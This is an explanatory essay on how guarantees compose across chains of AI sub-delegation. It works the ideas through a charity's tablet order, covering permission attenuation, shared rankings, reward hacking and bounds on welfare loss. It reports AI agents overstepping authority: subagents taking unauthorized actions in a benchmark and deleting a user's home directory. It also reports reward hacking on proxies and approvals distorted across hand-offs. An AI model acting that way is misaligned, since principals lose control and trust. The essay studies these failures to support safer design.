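# Assume-guarantee contracts and error accumulation across chains of AI sub-delegation

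## Delegation chains and what it means for a guarantee to compose

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Many agents can also pass part of their task to another agent, which may pass part of it on again. Developers build systems this way because a specialist agent often does a narrow job better than a generalist, and because several agents can work at the same time. However, the person who set the task then depends on agents they did not instruct and on messages between agents that they have not read.

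Even if every agent in a delegation chain faithfully serves the one that appointed it, the last agent may not serve the person at the top. Whether it does depends on what "faithfully" means. Under some definitions it does, under others it does with a loss that one can calculate, and under others it does not. Engineers face the same problem when they assemble a large system from parts. One of their tools for it is the assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume and what it must deliver when those assumptions hold.

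### The tablet order

A school charity asks an assistant agent to buy 200 tablets for at most $40,000, on time and from an approved supplier. The assistant delegates to a procurement agent, which delegates to a supplier-search agent, which picks a seller and delegates to a payment agent. The charity is the principal, the person or body whose goal the whole chain should serve. Every agent after the assistant is a sub-agent, because it takes its task from another agent. Each act of delegation is a link, including the charity's request to the assistant, so this chain has four agents and four links. A hand-off occurs when one agent passes instructions or results to the next. The order goes through three hand-offs to reach the payment agent, which can then spend $40,000 without ever having seen the charity's request.

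Human agents have less freedom than AI agents to appoint subagents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the law of agency to analyze AI systems, although the law does not currently count software as an agent. Kolt notes that a human agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency and the agent cannot reach the principal. AutoGPT, an early AI agent that Kolt discusses, could create its own subagents.

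In a chain, each agent appoints at most one other, while in a tree an agent may appoint several. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that lines of delegation can also merge again. Suppose the procurement agent splits the order between two search agents and gives each a ceiling of $40,000. Neither has more spending power than the agent that appointed it, yet together they can spend $80,000 without either exceeding its ceiling. Chains are the natural place to start because every route from the charity to a single payment is still a chain, but a guarantee for each route does not cover what the branches do jointly.

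### What delegation passes on

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses "delegation" to mean splitting up work and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. Delegation in this sense requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some way for the parties to establish trust. An assistant that tells the procurement agent "buy 200 tablets" has split off some work, but it has not yet settled how much the agent may spend, who is accountable if the tablets never arrive, or why the date matters. Delegation can also be recursive, as when an agent's job is to find other agents to do the work.

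Responsibility is the easier part. If A delegates to B and B to C, A has no agreement with C. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, B checks C's work and sends A signed evidence of that check, A checks both B's work and B's checking, and B remains answerable to A for whatever C did. Responsibility extends along the whole chain because the parties have agreed that it does. The charity then knows whom to blame if the tablets don't arrive, but these agreements don't ensure delivery.

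No agreement can pass intent down a chain in the same way. An agent that complies with every request that safety filters allow will pass on a small misunderstanding, and Tomašev and colleagues expect such mismatches to spread quickly as chains lengthen. They want agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous. They also suggest stopping points in long chains, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, so it is more useful as a list of what might be lost than as evidence of how often that happens.

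### Goal, competence and authority

The same paper defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegate can execute a task in line with "explicit constraints and implicit intent". This definition combines competence (how well an agent pursues something), authority (what it may do) and the goal (what the principal wants), and a delegation chain can lose any one of these while keeping the other two.

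If a hand-off drops the words "on time", the search agent finds the cheapest approved seller and has it paid. It has followed its instructions, but they no longer reflect the charity's goal. This resembles *goal drift*, a term that *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, through actions that may each look reasonable locally. If the search agent instead has the full brief but misses the best seller because it relied on an old stock page, the failure is a loss of competence. Kolt sees this as a frequent source of harm from AI agents, whereas legal and economic theory developed around human agents, whose typical failing is motivation.

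Authority is the one people most easily confuse with the goal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives two examples that distinguish them. An agent with permission to spend $100 on a courier exceeds its authority by spending $150. Another agent, sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, finds them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. It stayed within the authorized price but breached its duty of loyalty. The tablet order can go wrong in both ways. If the agents pay $43,000 for excellent tablets, they exceed their authority even if the charity would have been delighted with the tablets. If an agent pays $200 a tablet because the seller has a deal with the company that runs the agent, when an equally good tablet costs $180, it stays within its authority but fails the charity.

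*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 office tasks built on this separation. Each request has a goal, which is a set of required steps, and a boundary, which consists of reserved actions, sensitive items with their permitted audiences, and a constraint in ordinary language. In one task, the agents must check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing before the user approves. Nobody attacks the system, so any pressure to cross the boundary comes from trying to finish the task. Going from one level of supervising agents to three raised task completion by 4.6 points, so the deeper hierarchy would look better if only completion were scored, but it also raised the share of tasks with an unauthorized action from 2.7% to 19.8%. The number of agents and hand-offs grew along with the depth, so depth alone may not explain these changes.

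The failure also occurs outside benchmarks. Xu and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent running with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

### Policies, utility and expected welfare

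Putting numbers on such losses takes a little vocabulary. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed so far into what it does next. The rule may involve chance, in which case it returns a probability distribution: the possible actions with a probability for each, adding up to 1. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes its owner likes better. Expected welfare is the average of the principal's utility over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by how likely the policy makes it:

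W(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here π is the policy, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U is the principal's utility function.

Suppose the charity scores 200 tablets delivered on time at 100, 200 delivered late at 60 and no tablets at 0, and does not care about price below $40,000. Seller A delivers on time with probability 90% and late with probability 10%, so its expected welfare is 96. Seller B is cheaper, but it delivers on time with probability 70%, late with probability 25% and never with probability 5%, so its expected welfare is 85. A policy that selects B instead of A therefore lowers the charity's expected welfare by 11 points.

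*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the textbook account of a rational agent, which selects the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. A search agent may therefore be rational in choosing B if its measure is price alone. An agent with the charity's measure could also choose B if it misjudged the delivery odds. The charity is 11 points worse off in both cases, and an assessor who looks only at the purchase can't tell whether the agent's goal or its competence was at fault.

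### Three ways a chain of guarantees can turn out

A guarantee composes if guarantees for the separate links imply a stated guarantee for the whole chain. The simplest way to get this is with a transitive relation, one that holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Permissions can work like this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines scoped delegation with attenuation as the rule that a delegate may act only on a subset of the actions or resources open to the delegator. Suppose the charity approves twelve suppliers, the assistant passes on eight of them, the procurement agent passes on five of those, and the search agent passes on one. Because a subset of a subset is a subset, the payment agent can only pay a supplier on the charity's list. Adding more links does not weaken this guarantee.

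But it guarantees less than it may seem to. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, notes that an agent can act against its task while staying within its permissions, and that individually permitted actions can combine into a prohibited outcome, as with the two $40,000 ceilings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each hop so that losses further down can't exceed the scope granted at the start. That is fair as an upper limit, but for the charity the limit is the whole $40,000.

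Other guarantees compose with a loss that grows by a known rule. If each link preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, and the chain succeeds only when every link does, the probabilities multiply and the chance of failure after k links is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 3%, the charity's four-link chain fails about 11.5% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives 14.1% for five agents and 26.3% for ten. The 3% is an illustration, not a measurement. The formula assumes that each link has a 3% chance of failing when everything before it went right, and that no later agent notices a mistake and repairs it. The book also describes the result as the share of intent lost, which seems to me to read too much into the algebra, because ε is a probability and measures how often something is lost, not how much. The size of an error can follow a different rule, since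 a link may magnify the error it inherits as well as add its own.

Other relations can hold at every link and still fail end to end. One example is the rule "each agent chooses something that the party above it would accept". The charity accepts only sellers on its approved list. The assistant would choose a seller from that list, but it would also accept one whose approval is pending, and the procurement agent chooses such a seller. Each choice is acceptable to the party directly above, but the charity would reject the order. The rule fails to compose because the first link checks what the assistant would choose, the second checks what it would accept, and nothing connects the two. The rule would compose if each party also had to accept everything that the agent below it accepts, because what each agent accepts would then be a subset of what the party above accepts. Refinement, the replacement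 of a specification by a stricter one, relies on the same idea.

Messages can change in a similar way as agents pass them on. *EAIR* (2026), which covers interaction risks in enterprise multi-agent systems, describes a recorded run in which an approval was "manufactured across interactions" over five hops. Across the runs, 137 of 146 assessed first-hop summaries had dropped the manager's hedge. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a requirement that must hold before anyone acts can keep its information in the hand-off but become a caveat that the next agent may acknowledge and set aside.

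A guarantee can also compose across the whole chain and still not cover the property that matters. Valid signatures on every hand-off from the charity to the payment agent establish who sent each message, but they would be just as valid if the order were for 200 phone cases. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) distinguishes signatures from "intent fidelity", which here means that the order matches what the charity wanted.

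Real designs tend to mix exact and approximate guarantees. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a framework for delegation chains in US federal systems, has six deterministic properties, including that authority never escalates, and one probabilistic property. The probabilistic one is presumably the check on intent, which relies on a language model that caught 88.3% of malicious cases after fine-tuning and 1.7% before. This split is what one would expect, because software can compare two lists of permissions exactly but not the meaning of two paragraphs.

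### What an assessor has to decide

Anyone judging the charity's chain must make some choices before applying this mathematics, starting with what the chain must preserve. The requirement could be as strong as every agent ranking all possible purchases as the charity would, or as weak as the money going to an approved supplier. Each requirement corresponds to a different relation between the links, and so to a different rule for combining them.

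The assessor also needs to specify whose scale measures the loss. Seller B is an improvement when scored on price, and every agent in the chain could truthfully report that it lost nothing by its own measure. The 11-point loss appears only on the charity's scale. The assessor cannot add five points lost on the assistant's scale to five lost on the procurement agent's without first converting both to the charity's.

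Any guarantee also covers only a particular range of inputs and options. Agents that handled twelve familiar sellers well may do badly when a seller goes bankrupt halfway through the order, or when someone offers refurbished tablets. Chains make it harder to stay within that range, because later agents take their inputs from the outputs of earlier ones. A payment agent that passed its tests on tidy orders may receive kinds of orders that no tester thought of.

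Finally, the charity must decide how much loss to accept. If it tolerates a 5% chance of failure overall, and the multiplication rule applies, each of the four links can fail at most about 1.3% of the time. The charity can also set different limits for different failures. It might accept late tablets one time in twenty but refuse to pay an unapproved seller even once. It would then need a statistical guarantee about delivery and an exact one about payment from the same four agents.

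## Preserving the principal's ranking of outcomes

The charity could require every agent in the chain to rank the possible purchases as the charity would. Two parties have ordering invariance if they put every available option in the same order, ties included. They don't have to agree on how much better one option is than another, so the charity can score sellers out of 100 while the assistant scores them out of 5, as long as both lists are in the same order.

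On a fixed set of options, this relation is transitive. If the charity ranks seller A above seller B exactly when the assistant does, and the assistant does so exactly when the procurement agent does, then the charity and the procurement agent agree as well. The same reasoning covers ties and chains of any length, and nothing is lost along the way. (The payment agent does not choose a seller, so for the tablet order only the first three links matter here.)

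### When each agent sees a different menu

In practice, the links may not all cover the same sellers. Suppose the charity and the assistant agree on the order of sellers 1 to 8, the assistant and the procurement agent on sellers 3 to 10, and the procurement agent and the search agent on sellers 5 to 12. A pair of sellers is sure to keep its order from end to end only if every link covers both of them. The three links have only sellers 5 to 8 in common, so this holds for 6 of the 66 possible pairs. If the search agent buys from seller 11, all three agreements still hold, but they don't connect that choice to anything the charity ranked. Two more links, each shifted by another two sellers, would leave no sellers in common.

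This is awkward because the point of a search agent is to find sellers that nobody above it had thought of. The charity could confine it to the common list, but that gives up much of the benefit. Or all the parties could adopt one rule that can score any seller, such as earliest delivery first and then lowest price. The common menu would then be every seller the rule can score. Either way, each agent's ranking of two sellers must not depend on which others are on offer. An agent that always picks the mid-priced seller breaks this condition, because a new cheap seller can change its choice between the old ones.

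### Rankings under risk

Two parties who rank outcomes the same way can still disagree about gambles on them, and most purchases are gambles to some extent. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10 to a risk-neutral principal, who cares only about the average. The principal prefers an even gamble on 0 or 10, which averages 5, to a sure 4. If the agent values each outcome at the square root of the principal's number, its values are 0, 2 and about 3.16. It ranks the three outcomes as the principal does, but it values the gamble at only about 1.58, so it takes the sure 4, which it values at 2.

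One kind of rescaling does preserve the ranking of gambles. If U is the principal's utility and the agent uses

V = aU + b, with a greater than 0,

then the agent's average for any gamble is a times the principal's average, plus b, and the order can't change. This is a positive affine rescaling, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Such rescalings compose. If the next agent uses cV + d, with c also positive, then on the principal's scale it uses

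c(aU + b) + d = acU + (bc + d)

and ac is positive too.

This condition cannot be loosened if the agents must agree about every possible gamble. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) takes this fact from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The three outcomes above show why it holds. The principal is indifferent between a sure 4 and a 40% chance of 10 with nothing otherwise. An agent that ranks all gambles the same way must also be indifferent, so it must place the middle outcome 40% of the way from its lowest value to its highest, whereas the square-root agent places it 63% of the way up.

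A principal who compares outcomes without ever making a mistake reveals only how they rank, and Skalse and colleagues note that a ranking is insufficient when the environment involves chance. Comparisons that include mistakes can reveal more. If people err less often as the gap in value widens, and their errors follow a known curve, the error rate for a pair reveals the size of the gap. However, that result assumes unlimited data and exactly the right curve. It is probably safer to ask the charity directly whether it would rather have late tablets for certain or a 70% chance of tablets on time.

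### Tasks with several steps

A delegated task is usually a series of choices, each of which affects what the agent can do next. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, the environment for such a task consists of the states (the situations that can arise), the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. The value of a policy is the average total discounted reward it earns.

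Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one function into the other.

Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

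R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. Over a whole run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the search agent gains a bonus of 9 when it has collected three quotes, then loses 10 at the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the bonus.

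Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the order of policies unchanged.

S′-redistribution, named for the next state S′, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. In the tablet order, the seller that is on time 90% of the time is worth 96 to the charity. Suppose the assistant scores delivery on time at 95 and late delivery at 105. The average is also 96, so the assistant ranks this seller against any other option as the charity does, provided that they value the other option equally. The assistant would rather have the tablets late, but this has no effect because no policy can order a delivery that is certain to be late. The agreement between the charity and the assistant is limited to the gambles this environment offers.

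A change of environment can therefore break the agreement. Suppose a local shop has older tablets in stock, with a guaranteed value of 90 to everyone, and the seller's on-time delivery rate then falls to 50%. The table adds a procurement agent with its own scores.

| | On time | Late | Seller's value at 90% on time | Seller's value at 50% on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 100 | 60 | 96 | 80 |
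| Assistant | 95 | 105 | 96 | 100 |
| Procurement agent | 60 | 140 | 68 | 100 |

At 50%, the charity would switch to the shop, but the assistant would stay with the seller. Suppose someone tested the first link before the seller became unreliable and the second afterwards. Both would pass, because the charity and the assistant agree at 90%, and the assistant and the procurement agent agree at 50%. However, the charity and the procurement agent disagree in both conditions. Ordering invariance for policies therefore composes only if every link refers to the same environment, just as it composes for outcomes only on a common menu.

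Skalse and Abate give a starker example with an agent on a grid. On slippery ground, where a step may also carry the agent diagonally, their two reward functions agree that it should go right. When the ground stops being slippery, one function rewards going right and the other rewards going left. Even a small change in the odds of where a step leads can be enough to cause such a disagreement. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learning method cannot distinguish reward functions that differ by S′-redistribution, then wherever the odds have changed, the average reward it learns for an action could be anything. The result concerns what the data rule out, so a particular method may still do well in practice. It also requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If they can't, S′-redistribution alone changes nothing, although its combination with potential shaping can still depend on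 the odds.

Changing the discount factor breaks potential shaping in a similar way. If the search agent's γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the later deduction of 10 offsets only 5 points of the 9-point bonus, so the agent gains 4 points by collecting quotes whether or not they help the charity.

### Ruling out reversals only

The charity may not need full agreement, only agents that never strictly prefer the worse of two options. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this weaker relation. Reward hacking occurs when an agent pursues a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, and does badly on the true reward as a result. Two reward functions are hackable if, for some pair of policies, one function ranks the first policy strictly higher and the other ranks it strictly lower. Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie under either function does not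 count as a disagreement.

But unhackability does not compose. Suppose the charity prefers offer A to offer B, the assistant is indifferent, and the procurement agent prefers B. Neither link reverses a strict preference, but the procurement agent's ranking is the opposite of the charity's. Dropping the words "on time" can cause this, because prompt and slow sellers then tie, and the next agent breaks the tie by price.

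Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0], is unhackable with respect to the true reward, [1, 1, 1]. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are truly worth twice as much. A proxy can also ignore smaller differences in value and remain unhackable, as [1, 1, 1] does when the true values are [1, 1.5, 2]. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, 2 to 1, although together they are truly worth 2.5 and the kitchen is worth 3.

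The two safe cases make an unsafe chain when combined. Suppose the householder values cleaning three rooms at [1, 1.5, 2], with the attic first and the kitchen last. The first agent works to [1, 1, 1] and the second to [1, 1, 0]. Both links are unhackable, but the householder prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic, 2 to 1, while the second agent prefers to clean the attic, 1 to 0. The first agent treats the rooms as equal, and the second then ranks the attic and kitchen in the reverse of the householder's order.

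A special case called simplification avoids this. One reward function simplifies another, over a given set of policies, if it keeps every tie, never reverses a strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. The first link in the robot chain is a simplification, but the second is not, because it breaks the first agent's tie between the attic and the kitchen.

If each agent's reward simplifies that of the party above it, the last agent's reward simplifies the principal's. A strict preference either survives a link or becomes a tie, and once it is a tie it stays one. The definition also helps when delegation branches. Skalse and colleagues show that two simplifications of the same reward function are unhackable with each other, so two search agents that both simplify the procurement agent's reward will never strictly contradict each other. The reverse arrangement is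 unsafe. Two parties whose rewards both simplify to the same third one may disagree about everything, because complete indifference is a simplification of any reward that has preferences at all. (The paper calls the opposite of simplification "refinement", but this is not the refinement of specifications that engineers use.)

A chain of simplifications can still lead to a worse outcome, even if it never reverses the principal's ranking. An agent that is indifferent between tablets arriving on time and arriving late may choose the late option, and the charity then loses 40 points.

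The larger difficulty arises when policies may be stochastic, meaning that they can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies, and neither is indifferent among all of them, then they order every policy alike. Suppose the charity scores tablets at 100 if they arrive on time, 60 if they arrive late and 0 if they never arrive, and an agent simplifies this by giving 100 to tablets whenever they arrive. The two never rank certain outcomes in opposite orders, but they can disagree about gambles. Given a choice between a certain late delivery and a 70% chance of delivery on time with a 30% chance of nothing, the charity prefers the gamble, 70 to 60, and the agent prefers the late delivery, 100 to 70.

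The general proof is short for policies that can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose one policy is best under both reward functions and another is worst under both. Choosing between them at random, with varying odds, gives mixtures of every value in between. Suppose some other policy has the same value as one mixture under the first function and the same value as a different mixture under the second. A mixture halfway between those two is better than that policy under one function and worse under the other, so the functions are hackable. For policies that depend only on the current state, the proof requires a longer geometric argument but reaches the same conclusion.

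Restricting the agents to policies within any fixed margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help either, because the result still holds for the set of all such policies. Restricting them to a finite set does help. If the policies in that set don't all behave alike, every reward function has an unhackable partner that ranks them differently and doesn't rate them all equally. So if the charity wants to rely on the weaker relation, it should give the search agent a fixed list of sellers with known delivery odds and not let it randomize among them.

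Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that are excellent for the principal but score badly on the proxy, and an agent pursuing the proxy is unlikely to find them. Also, a hackable pair makes reward hacking possible but not certain.

### Counting disagreements

If the rankings don't match perfectly, an assessor can count the pairs that come out in the opposite order. The sum of these counts along a chain is an upper limit on the number of pairs reversed from end to end, because any such pair must have been reversed at one or more links. If the three links that rank the twelve sellers reverse 1, 2 and 1 pairs, the charity and the search agent disagree about at most 4 of the 66 pairs. They may disagree about fewer, since a second reversal of the same pair restores the original order.

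The limit can fail when rankings contain ties and the assessor counts only strict reversals. In the example of offers A and B, that count is 0 at each link but 1 for the chain. The assessor can fix this by counting half a disagreement whenever one party is indifferent and the other is not. Each link then contributes a half, and the total is 1, which matches the count for the chain.

The number of reversals may be a poor measure of how much the charity loses. Suppose the best seller is worth 96 to the charity, the second is worth 20, and the other ten are worth less. Swapping the top two is a single reversal, but it makes the search agent buy from the second seller, and the charity loses 76 points. Reversing the order of all eleven sellers below the best one produces 55 reversals, and the charity loses nothing while the best seller has stock. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals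 where the true values differ by less than some tolerance, which helps with harmless swaps but requires numbers on the principal's scale. STARC, a distance between reward functions defined by Skalse and Abate, also requires such numbers. It is zero exactly when the two functions order all policies the same way.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), starts from the possibility that a few errors in a proxy reward cause most of the harm. In one example, a driving task uses average speed as the proxy, which could lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. The method collects human preferences between pairs of runs. It tries to leave the reward unchanged for pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, and for the others it mainly lowers the reward of the run that people liked less. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks,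 it matched or beat every alternative tested and needed substantially fewer preferences to learn good policies. Each test used a single proxy rather than a chain.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly compare what the agent does when it optimizes the current reward with what a reference policy does. An assessor can usefully choose pairs the same way. For the tablet order, the assessor would ask the charity to compare the search agent's actual choice with the one a careful human buyer would make. That pair is more likely to expose an expensive reversal than two sellers drawn at random from the list.

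### When to require a shared ranking

Ordering invariance suits a task with a known, stable list of options that the agent may have to work down. If the first seller has sold out, the charity wants the agent to try the second seller on the charity's list, then the third. It also suits parties with no common scale, since nobody needs to convert anyone else's points. It is a poor fit for open-ended searches, or for markets where delivery odds change from week to week.

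If only the first choice will ever matter, the agent doesn't need to share the principal's full ranking. A shared ranking is also hard to verify from behavior. Skalse and Abate show that in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, two reward functions can have the same best policies and still order the rest differently. The search agent could buy from the charity's favorite seller a hundred times, and the charity might discover only when that seller closes that the agent's second choice is the charity's last.

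If the charity and the search agent rank even one pair of options in opposite orders, the guarantee has failed. The kind of pair helps locate the cause. If the two agree on sure outcomes but not on gambles, they probably space the outcomes differently, as the square-root agent did. If they agreed until a supplier became less reliable, the agent may have been scoring late deliveries differently all along. If a middle agent is indifferent between the two options, the assessor should check what that agent was told, because the hand-off may have left out the detail that mattered to the charity.

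## Bounding the welfare lost over several delegations

If the agents share the charity's ranking only roughly, the charity needs to know how much it can lose. Welfare loss is the value of a stated benchmark minus the value of the actual outcome, both measured on the principal's own scale. For the tablet order, the benchmark is the best available seller, which is worth 96 points to the charity. Dividing all the points by 100 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

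How losses at separate links combine depends on what the assessor has measured. They can add or multiply, and a link can also magnify a loss it inherits.

### Adding losses on the principal's scale

Imagine stopping the chain after each link and letting the agent at that point finish the job. Let W₀ be the benchmark, W₁ the charity's expected welfare if the assistant finished the job, W₂ its expected welfare if the procurement agent did, and so on. The loss at link i is Wᵢ₋₁ − Wᵢ, and the losses add up to

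(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (Wₖ₋₁ − Wₖ) = W₀ − Wₖ

because every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is a telescoping sum.

Suppose the assistant would have achieved 0.94 by itself and the procurement agent 0.91. The search agent picks seller B, worth 0.85. The payment agent then pays two days late, which makes on-time delivery less likely and lowers the result to 0.83. The charity's four losses are 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.02, for a total of 0.13.

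This rule holds however the agents work. A loss can be negative, as when the procurement agent notices a mistake in the assistant's brief and corrects it. If the assessor knows only an upper limit on the loss at each link, the sum of those limits is an upper limit on the loss over the chain.

Measuring the losses is harder than doing the arithmetic. Each loss must be measured on the charity's scale, relative to the previous link's result. That result is hypothetical, because the assistant did not buy any tablets. One practical method is to have the same competent buyer carry out the instructions as they stood after each hand-off, and to score every purchase as the charity would.

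### When each agent has a slightly different goal

The assessor may instead know how far apart the agents' goals are. Let U₀ be the charity's utility function and Uᵢ that of the agent after link i. Suppose the two parties' scores for any option differ by at most η at each link, and the last agent chooses an option y that it scores within ε of its own best option. Let x be the charity's best option.

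Each link moves an option's score by at most η, so the last agent's score for any option is within H of the charity's, where H is the sum of the η's along the chain. Then

U₀(y) ≥ Uₖ(y) − H

Uₖ(y) ≥ Uₖ(x) − ε

Uₖ(x) ≥ U₀(x) − H

The first and third lines convert scores between the two scales, and the second holds because y is within ε of the last agent's best. Together they give U₀(y) ≥ U₀(x) − ε − 2H, so the charity loses at most ε + 2H.

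Suppose the search agent leaves the choice of seller to the payment agent, so all four links count toward H. If η is 0.02 at every link and ε is 0.05, then H is 0.08 and the charity loses at most 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21.

H counts twice because the last agent may undervalue the charity's best option and also overvalue the one it picks. Suppose the charity values seller A at 0.90 and seller B at 0.69, and each agent scores A 0.02 lower and B 0.02 higher than the agent before it. The payment agent then values A at 0.82 and B at 0.77. Since B is within 0.05 of the agent's best option, the agent may choose B, and the charity loses the full 0.21. No smaller limit is possible without more information, although in practice some of the differences will probably cancel.

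*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves the same factor of two for a single link and an agent that follows its own scores exactly. It also shows how to find η for a task with several steps. If two reward functions differ by at most δ on any step, the values they give to any policy differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A difference of 0.002 per step gives an η of 0.02 when γ is 0.9, but 0.2 when γ is 0.99, which is too large to be of much use over four links.

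To measure η, the assessor can have both parties score the same options and take the largest gap between their scores. The options should include unattractive ones, because the bound has to cover whatever the last agent chooses. Before comparing, the assessor should rescale each agent's scores to match those of the party above as closely as possible. For example, an agent that scores sellers out of 5 may agree perfectly with the charity once its scores are divided by 5, in which case its ε must also be divided by 5.

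### Losses that agents report on their own scales

Adding up the losses that each agent reports is a common error. Converting the reports to the same units does not correct it, because the agents may still value the same seller differently.

Suppose each agent narrows the list of sellers before passing it on, and the best seller it keeps is within ε of the best one it received, by its own scoring. At each link, the top score can fall by up to η because a new agent does the scoring, and by up to ε because of the narrowing. Converting the last agent's score back to the charity's scale can lower it by up to another η per link. The charity therefore loses at most the sum of the ε's plus twice the sum of the η's.

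With ε at 0.05 and η at 0.02 for all four links, the limit is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, while the shortcut gives 0.20. If all four agents truthfully report that they lost nothing, the shortcut gives 0, but the charity may still have lost 0.16.

### A limit that holds in every situation

An average can hide a large loss in a rare situation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a stricter standard. Given the human's reward function R, a policy π is ε-value aligned in an environment if

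V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V*(s) is the most that any policy could earn from state s onward, and V^π(s) is what π earns from there. Both values use the human's reward. Exact alignment is the case where ε is 0.

Suppose the chain normally loses 0.02, but loses 0.40 if the seller goes bankrupt, because the chain then waits for the tablets instead of ordering new ones. If the seller goes bankrupt in one order out of a hundred, the average loss is about 0.024. However, the chain is not 0.05-value aligned, because its loss exceeds 0.05 when the seller is bankrupt.

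Exact alignment can be preserved across a chain of delegations. Brown and colleagues note that an agent that always acts optimally for its own reward function is exactly aligned with a human if every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the human. If this holds at every link and the environment stays the same, each agent's optimal policies are a subset of its delegator's, so all of the last agent's optimal policies are also optimal for the charity.

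This guarantee can fail, though, if the agent accepts a choice slightly below its best. Suppose seller A is worth 0.96 to the charity and seller B 0.20, while the agent values them at 0.96 and 0.95. The charity and the agent both prefer A, but an agent that accepts anything within 0.01 of its best may buy from B, and the charity then loses 0.76. An approximate guarantee must therefore account for the gap between the agent's utilities and the charity's, as well as the agent's shortfall from its own best.

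Brown and colleagues compare their alignment check to a driving test. They look for the smallest set of questions that keeps the rates at which misaligned agents pass and aligned agents fail within chosen limits. They prove that a short test can establish exact alignment if the agent acts optimally for a reward function that is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. The questions can be about rewards, the values of states and actions, or which of two courses of action the agent prefers. Asking only what the agent would do in given states cannot establish exact alignment.

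Because the definition refers only to a policy and the human's reward, the charity could also test the whole chain as a single agent. It would then need no rule for combining links, but it would have to repeat the test whenever someone replaced an agent.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Finding η requires a sensible scale for every agent. For tasks with several steps, STARC (standardised reward comparison) provides one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 gives one that is numerically far from the original but ranks policies the same way. A reward function made of tiny numbers is also very close to its own negative, which ranks policies in reverse.

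STARC standardizes each reward function before comparing them. It starts by removing the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution, since neither changes the order of policies. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, let V(s) be its value from state s, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with

c(R)(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

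This is how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy throughout. The next step divides all these numbers by their overall size to remove the effect of positive scaling, or leaves them at zero if they are all zero. The last step measures the distance between the two standardized functions.

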